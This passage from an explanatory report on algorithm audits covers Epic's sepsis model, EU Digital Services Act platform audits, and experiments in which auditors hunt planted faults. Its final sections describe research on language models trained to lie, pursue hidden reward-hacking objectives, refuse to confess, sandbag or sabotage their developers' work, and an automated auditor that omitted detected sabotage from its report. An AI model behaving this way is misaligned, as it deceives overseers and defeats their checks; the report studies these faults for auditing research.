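| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. By the third measure, the model was no better than chance.

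The likely explanation is that the model's scores partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, because antibiotics were among its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises. A test that counts this later score credits the model with a prediction the doctor had already made, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Another possible explanation is that the model had less data to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell when they moved to the earliest window, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So the shortage of early data probably explains some of the decline, and leakage some of the rest.

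### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It told Healthcare IT News (Jercich) that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team rather than to ward doctors and nurses. It said they had also not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it, and that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic also told Pew that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two published studies of the product.

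The objection about the threshold is weak. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUROC. To find the 183 patients, staff would have had to check 6,971, or about 38 for each one. Later tests of the second version suggest that the objection about local tuning was stronger.

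Epic released that version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, based on a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Epic also replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's publication can't have prompted the overhaul, though it may have influenced the later work.

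Epic's repairs reach patients only when their hospital installs the new version, and many customers have been slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Tests of the second version

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. Two of them, Singh and Andrew Wong, had also worked on the 2021 study that criticized the original. The new version beat the original on every measure at all four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at the nearby Tufts Medicine hospitals without training it on local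 data. All three studies used forms of the Sepsis-3 definition, and their results can be compared at a sensitivity of about 60%.

| Study | Trained on local patients | AUROC per hospital stay | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

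These AUROCs are close to or better than Epic's own figures for the new version. The lower positive predictive value at Tufts is consistent with a benefit from local training but doesn't prove one, because the hospitals and methods also differed.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

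Even a model with a good AUROC gives staff many false alarms. The Ohio system had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but a positive predictive value of only 20%. Oregon's AUROC was 0.85, yet its positive predictive value was 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients tested there. A hospital therefore can't predict its false alarm rate from another hospital's AUROC. It can't safely copy another hospital's threshold either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while the Georgia hospitals could set theirs at 37.

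The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if standard blood count results are not yet available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the usual way of scoring such models. Most studies give each patient a single score, typically the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. But a nurse sees an alert at a particular hour and needs to know whether sepsis is likely soon. When the researchers tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC at Tufts fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false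 alerts per true alert rose from six to 24. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over the next eight hours and found a much smaller decline, from 0.89 to 0.84, so the size of the problem may depend on the hospital, the local training or how researchers do the calculation.

None of these studies established whether the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But alerts can also lead staff to diagnose milder cases. If a hospital has 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 die, adding 50 patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway lowers the death rate from 20% to 13%, even if the alerts saved no one.

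### Why a result lapses

Companies complain that audits go out of date, and the sepsis studies show several ways this can happen. The simplest is that the company releases a new version of the product. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, published in 2026, reported an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested its first-generation models. Hospitals that run the original model can still use the average, but it is weak evidence of how well the second version performs.

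A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, used public hospital data to train a model on the same kinds of inputs as Epic's. That model's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Because it only imitated Epic's model, the figures don't show how fast Epic's declined. STAT had separately found that Epic's model became less accurate as the mix of patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022). But Dutta and colleagues looked for a decline week by week over about six months and found none.

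The model's alerts can change the clinical decisions used to measure its accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, researchers count a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can turn a doubtful case into one that counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed steady after the four health systems switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. But those systems had already been using alerts from the original model, so the comparison can't rule out an effect common to both versions.

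Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this problem by running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. A silent test gives a hospital a cleaner measure of accuracy before launch, but it can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so the hospital has to keep checking after it turns them on.

Models sometimes perform well in outside validation. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took a sepsis model developed at Duke University's hospitals, tested it in emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health, and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Summa could not have known from Duke's results alone that the model would perform this well at its own sites.

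Epic says it also advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. Pew warns that this takes significant investment and regular attention. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them first.

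## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Hospitals can choose whether to check a sepsis model, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor to check their services every year and to publish the results. The European Commission also investigates and fines these companies under the same law, so we can sometimes compare an auditor's opinion with a regulator's finding on the same point.

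### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Act requires yearly audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The first audits covered 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store, Google Search and Wikipedia. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission last added services in August 2026, when it designated Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine.

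The audit covers the platform's duties under the Act, from handling reports of illegal content to labelling advertisements, and any codes of conduct the company has signed under the Act. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an independent auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services in the past year, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and must provide the data and access to premises that the audit requires.

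The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion. If an opinion is less than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company publishes a reply called an audit implementation report. The company can reject a recommendation but must explain why.

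The Act sets specific duties for recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or products each user sees. A platform must explain in plain language the main factors that determine its recommendations (Article 27) and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). Platforms also have broader duties concerning "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Every year, a platform must assess how its services, including its recommender systems, contribute to these risks (Article 34), and it must take effective steps to reduce them (Article 35).

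On these broader duties, the auditor checks the company's assessment of itself. The auditor could check only whether the company followed a sensible procedure, or also whether it reached the right conclusions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the Act requires both, because under Article 37 the auditor must assess whether the company complies, not just whether it took steps towards complying. He concedes that the Commission's detailed rules are ambiguous. They require the auditor to assess whether the company identified its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are effective, but most of them concern how the company carried out its assessment, which could support a purely procedural audit.

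### How the opinions were spread

Three of the four largest accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which appeared in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and five Google services. Deloitte audited Bing, LinkedIn, Booking.com and Zalando, and KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing algorithms.

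KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares these audits with the second round, published in late 2025. KPMG reviewed its own work along with its competitors', but its figures are the most complete available.

| Opinions on individual duties | First round, 19 services | Second round, 23 services |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
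| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Zornetta's count of the first round seems to describe the same results as KPMG's under different labels. Auditors found only 39 of the 1,305 duties that applied, or 3%, "not compliant", but they found another 93 "partly compliant". Together these make up 11% of the duties, leaving out the 110 on which auditors reached no verdict, and KPMG's share of negative opinions is also 11%.

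The overall opinion on each service is much less informative, because it does not distinguish a service with one or two minor failures from one with many. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, including several with positive opinions on at least 90% of their duties.

Comparisons between years are also difficult. Wikipedia met all 77 of its duties in the first round, but in the second it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service, 23%, from the same auditor. Such a large change in one year may reflect the auditing as much as Wikipedia's compliance. Part of it may come from how the results were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

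### Why auditors declined to give opinions

In the first round, auditors gave no verdict on 110 duties, about 8% of the total. They lacked evidence for 57 of these, 48 of them at Booking.com and Zalando. The other 53, at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, were duties the Commission was already investigating.

Those 53 included some of the most important duties in the Act. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on risk assessment, protection of minors and data access for researchers. KPMG gave no opinion on six of TikTok's duties. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the central duty to assess systemic risks for 18% of services, and gave a positive opinion on it for only 32%.

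EY reasoned that it could not be sure it had seen enough evidence, because the Commission might hold evidence that contradicted EY's. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. He thinks the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

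Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY could not blame a lack of access either, since it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited the audit. EY's reasoning would justify declining almost any opinion, because an auditor can never rule out that someone else holds contrary evidence. Auditors can give opinions on duties under investigation, as FTI did when the Commission was investigating X's risk assessments.

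### What platforms did about negative opinions

FTI gave X negative opinions on both assessing and reducing systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their spread. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and thought it could also create risk because the posts stayed online.

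X refused to follow these recommendations. According to Albert, its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. X had nine negative opinions in the first round and none in the second, though BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

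Pornhub also rejected its auditor's view and refused to introduce age verification across the site, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). It argued that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, did not accept the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but only a regulator can compel the company to act on that finding.

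Other results improved. In the first round, 13% to 25% of opinions on each of the specific duties for recommender systems were negative, and in the second round none were. The share of negative opinions on manipulative design fell from 26% to 5%. But the share rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to their handling of reported content, with little evidence yet that these would last.

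These figures do not show whether a platform fixed a fault or its auditor interpreted the duty more generously in the second year. Four of the 23 services were also new.

### Auditors' opinions and the Commission's findings

In three cases, the Commission finished its work on a duty that an auditor had already considered or should have considered. Two other cases are still unfinished.

| Service and duty | First auditor's opinion | Commission's result |
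|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI: compliant | Breach, December 2025 |
| AliExpress: assessing and reducing risks | KPMG: no opinion | Breach, July 2026 |
| TikTok: public archive of advertisements | KPMG: no opinion | Binding commitments, no fine |
| X: assessing and reducing risks | FTI: negative | Undecided when Albert wrote in December 2025 |
| Temu: sale of illegal products | No audit published by December 2025 | Breach, 2026 |

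The clearest disagreement is over Article 40(12), which requires platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. Zornetta reports that FTI reviewed X's internal processes and found X compliant. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including a breach of this article. According to EU Reporter, the Commission found that X's procedures put unnecessary barriers in researchers' way. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that researchers could no longer get the data independently.

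The disagreement more likely comes from the kind of evidence FTI and the Commission each used than from differences in scope or timing. A procedure for handling researchers' applications can look adequate to someone reviewing it inside the company, while researchers who apply can't get the data. FTI and the Commission were applying the same article to the same platform. The audit by FTI Consulting (2024) covered the year to 23 August 2024, and the Commission had already brought preliminary charges on the same point. If the Commission is right, FTI's opinion gave false assurance.

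The same fine covered X's advertisement archive, which lacked essential data and was hard to access. X cited the conclusions of its independent audit in its defense, but the Commission still found a breach.

AliExpress's first audit gave no opinion on the duties for which the company was later fined. The European Commission fined it €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025, so it overlapped with the first audit. But KPMG had declined to give an opinion on these duties because of the Commission's investigation, so its audit neither cleared AliExpress of the failures nor warned of them.

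The Commission criticised matters that an auditor with access to the company could have examined. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) lists inadequate staffing, the effects of the recommender and advertising systems, and flaws in how AliExpress measured its performance. KPMG had recommended a clearer internal policy on when to carry out an extra risk assessment. That may have been good advice, but following it would not have shown whether enough people were checking for dangerous toys. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements.

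The TikTok case is a weaker test. KPMG gave no opinion on the advertising archive, and Compact (2026), in an article by KPMG authors, reports that the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok instead of imposing a fine. Such commitments can fix a fault without settling whether the company broke the law, so even if KPMG had given a clear opinion, there might have been no Commission finding to compare it with.

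Auditors and EU officials come closest to agreeing on Pornhub, since FTI found that the site lacked the age checks officials had called for. The Commission may yet reach a decision that matches FTI's negative opinions on X's risk assessments.

In all three concluded cases, the auditor did not report the problem in the first round. Three cases are too few for a detection rate, and they were not chosen at random, because the Commission tends to investigate where it already suspects a breach. They also make FTI look unfairly worse than its competitors, because it risked being wrong by giving an opinion on researchers' access. If every auditor declines to judge duties under investigation, the Commission can contradict only opinions written before an investigation began, which removes the best opportunity to check the auditors' accuracy.

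### Open questions turned into checklists

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditing firms would standardise the audits until they no longer included ambitious methods for testing algorithms. Much of what Holznagel and Albert found in the reports fits that warning.

If a company can define the criteria for its own audit, the auditor may confirm that the company meets its own definitions without establishing that it obeys the law. EY's agreement with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. In its Facebook audit, EY used the text of each duty as the criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called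 one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

This approach can miss problems, for example in how platforms meet their duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice to turn profiling off. EY did not mention the problem or consider whether the law requires the choice to last. Holznagel found little sign that auditors had tried out the platforms' features in varied ways, as a user would.

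EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code, and confirmed that the main factors behind its recommendations matched the public description. This check required access that outsiders lack, but it tested whether YouTube described its system accurately, not whether the system promotes harmful videos. EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

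Auditors treated risk assessments in much the same way. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. Albert found that auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when this applies. The auditors did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required the harder judgment of what counts as critical.

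Even the more limited checks varied between audit firms. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked one narrow duty, letting influencers label paid posts, and finds that what the auditors documented varied significantly. Zornetta also found that few auditors had systematically compared platforms' published content moderation figures with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions.

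The auditors can fairly reply that the law gave them little guidance. There is no agreed benchmark for how much risk to elections or public health is acceptable, yet the Act requires "reasonable assurance", meaning an auditor must be confident enough to state that a company complies. An accounting firm is poorly placed to decide what counts as a serious risk to democracy, and a firm that tried would be imposing its own view. KPMG also attributes the many comments on risk assessments to broad wording and calls for more guidance.

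That defence is weaker for the specific duties. FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions to judge whether they were in plain language. An auditor could also have switched off profiling on Facebook and checked the setting a day later. Neither test requires the auditor to take a view on how democracy should work. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law will sometimes disagree, but thinks that open disagreement would help regulators, companies and campaigners work out what the law means.

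Guidance is also starting to fill some of the gaps. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies in the third round now compare their own practices with the guidelines, though that round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. An auditor can use the guidelines to judge a platform's age checks instead of inventing a standard or relying on the company's.

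### The value of a yearly record

A checklist can still catch faults. Zornetta found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms examined. Booking.com failed 17 of the 80 duties that applied to it. These are faults in reporting and procedure, but they can leave users worse off, for example when a complaint goes unanswered.

The reports also disclose rules that platforms had kept to themselves. For example, Facebook starts to restrict people who often post clearly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. EY did not object to the threshold, but now that it is public, others can. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first reports the most comprehensive and independent account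 of these platforms so far.

Yearly audits may also change what companies do before the auditor arrives. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, another article from KPMG, says the Act prompted a great deal of compliance work. KPMG benefits from this claim, but the fall in negative opinions on recommender systems is consistent with it. Comparing audits across years also shows when a company has not acted, as with Pornhub, and makes it easy to see that X's negative opinions disappeared when its auditor changed.

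A parent can't tell from any of this whether a platform is safe for a child. Scott and Jahangir write that the reports in general measure companies against the Act's requirements and do not establish whether users are safe. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) examines the platforms' own assessments and concludes that, in their current form, they are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. An auditor who checks only whether such an assessment is complete can't make up for what it leaves out.

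ChatGPT's designation will make it harder for auditors to keep avoiding judgments about algorithms. On a shopping site, an auditor can decline to assess the recommender system and still check sellers' identities, complaints and advertising. A chatbot's answers come from the model, so an auditor who declined to assess the model would leave out most of what users see.

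## Experiments in which auditors look for a known fault

Experiments give the clearest evidence of how often auditors detect faults, because an experimenter who plants a fault, or can calculate its exact size, knows the right answer before the audit begins. The experimenter can count the faults that auditors miss and, if some of the systems are sound, the false alarms. When the European Commission contradicts a platform's auditor, by contrast, we learn about one missed fault but not about any that both of them missed. In an experiment, researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the auditor's access to the model, and measure the difference it makes.

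### How chance can hide a gap

Even with a sound method and an honest auditee, an auditor can get the wrong answer from too little data. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women in an auditor's sample, a gap of 10 points and an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly:

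(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If an auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true gap. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the tool might have no gap or slightly favour women. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14 points, which excludes equal selection rates.

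To turn this into a detection rate, suppose the true gap is 10 points and the auditor reports a disparity only if the interval excludes zero.

| People in each group | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Chance that the auditor reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 to 24 points | 30% |
| 385 | 3 to 17 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 6 to 14 points | More than 99% |

An auditor with 100 people in each group would therefore miss this disparity more often than not, without making any mistake. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for working out the necessary sample in advance. For two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detection requires about this many people in each:

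n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the calculation squares the gap. To detect a gap between 50% and 45%, the auditor would need about 1,560 people in each group. Some measures need more data than others. In one example from Singh and colleagues, comparing how often a model correctly identified positive cases in each group required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

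In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia. The model was slightly biased against Black people, with a gap of 7 points. More than 10% of audits with 1,000 people, and 25% of those with 500, wrongly found bias against white people. Sampling error alone would produce fewer of these reversals, and retraining the model and resampling the data in the simulation probably added variation. Reversals were highly unlikely when the model was heavily biased.

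Chance can also make a tool's selection rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Lum and colleagues showing that sampling error can inflate summary measures of disparity. Suppose a tool selects half of the people in each of five groups in the long run, and an auditor samples 100 people from each. The highest and lowest selection rates in the sample will differ by about 12 percentage points on average. An auditor who reports only the largest gap will therefore tend to exaggerate it. More data reduces this error but can't correct for applicants who withhold their race, a common problem in New York's audits.

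### Trading access for data and computing power

A company that won't let an auditor see inside its model might agree to provide more data instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this is a good trade. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and compute. Access ranged from the audited model's answers alone to the activations in its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had, and compute meant the size of the auditor's own network.

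In the first of three tasks, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps by rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. More queries reduced the auditor's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if its network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, but more access by only 1 to 3.

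This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor needs enough outputs to measure it, and seeing how the model produced them adds little. A company could therefore keep its model weights secret and still allow a good audit of this kind. It could often protect people's privacy too. When Zaccour and colleagues gave auditors only the totals for each group, with random noise added to hide individuals, the estimates stayed accurate unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. But an auditor would need more than totals to find out why the gap exists.

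The second task was to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost.

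Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many swapped answers undetected. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model. The difficulty of detecting swaps is a serious problem for black-box audits that rely on the developer to pass on the model's answers. It matters less when auditors can use a product as ordinary customers do, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face software, because the developer may not know which queries come from an auditor.

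In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly. The auditor learned from labelled transcripts and then judged new ones without seeing the instructions.

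| AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using one hidden layer and 100 transcripts worked slightly better than using 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and using one hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts worked best. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.90 ranks an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie in one pair out of ten, compared with one in 50 at 0.98. Each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less, and a network 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

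But these averages combine very different results for different models. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor achieved an AUROC of 0.91 for Google's Gemma model but 0.78 for Mistral's. Mistral's was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping the auditor. A rule that gave auditors one hidden layer might therefore give them more access than they need for one model and too little for another.

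The auditors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one test by Goyal and colleagues, for example, models denied knowing the answer to a question when the person asking had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the auditors' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On one kind of lie, it was slightly below chance for two of the models. More data often made these results worse, and more access sometimes did too. The auditors had probably learned clues specific to the lies they trained on, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. A company that quoted only the 0.99 would badly mislead customers about how well the audit would catch a new kind of lie.

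### The search for a hidden objective

The auditors in those experiments knew exactly what they were looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a test closer to a real investigation, which they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, seeking high scores in ways that the model's trainers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, and that the team that could only query the model failed.

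This result is often cited as evidence for deeper access, although only one team went without it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The same people can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

Researchers can repeat the game with AI auditors because they start afresh each time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built three such auditors and described the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One could chat with the model from Marks and colleagues' game, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its internal workings. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and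 pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools for searching the data and interpreting the model were key to its success, which supports the explanation that access made the difference between the human teams. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditor, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

One of the remaining two auditors wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched widely for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

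For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring a country's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, it did so in 58.0%. That tool has a second AI write many varied openings, which the model continues as plain text. This is still a black-box method, but it uses access that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

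Tools for looking inside the model were less successful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more thoroughly against confession, they made the auditor slightly worse. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The auditor wasted time on them, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

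The 58.0% and 35.5% figures only partly measure an audit's accuracy, because every model in the benchmark had a planted fault and the auditor could make ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. To count false alarms, an experiment must also include models without a planted fault.

In two experiments, auditors looked for a known fault, with very different results. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their colleagues prepared five models. Two of them were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed how capable they were. The auditors at first classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly judged all three of the other models to be sandbagging. After they were allowed to train the models further, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct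 answers on average.

Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified all five within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, whereas a rival team had designed the sandbagging models to fool the auditors. The result is therefore reassuring about crude sabotage but is little evidence about the subtle kind. The audit was also first-party, with access that an outsider might not get.

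The automated auditor on its own caught only one of the three saboteurs, even though it had collected the evidence against the other two. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and in its notes on individual transcripts it almost always identified the sabotage correctly. But it left these examples out of its overall report, and the average scores obscured them among many milder problems. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor can therefore detect a fault and still fail to report it, even without pressure from a client or any intent to hide it.

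### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, before most of these experiments, and described several things an auditor could do with it.

- **Search for failures efficiently.** An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. An auditor without them has to rely more on trial and error.
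- **Check what the model represents.** Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If the auditor can show that the chatbot's activations contain no information about those politics, this is stronger evidence than any number of unbiased answers.
- **Train the model further.** A harmful ability that the developer has suppressed may return after a little more training.
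- **Read the records.** Training data, design documents and the developer's own test results can suggest where to look, and help trace a fault to its cause.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and notes that black-box methods work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This leaves open which audits need more. Casper and colleagues think companies can manage the risks, for example by letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or by inviting them to work in a secure room. How much access companies should give, and on what terms, is still disputed.

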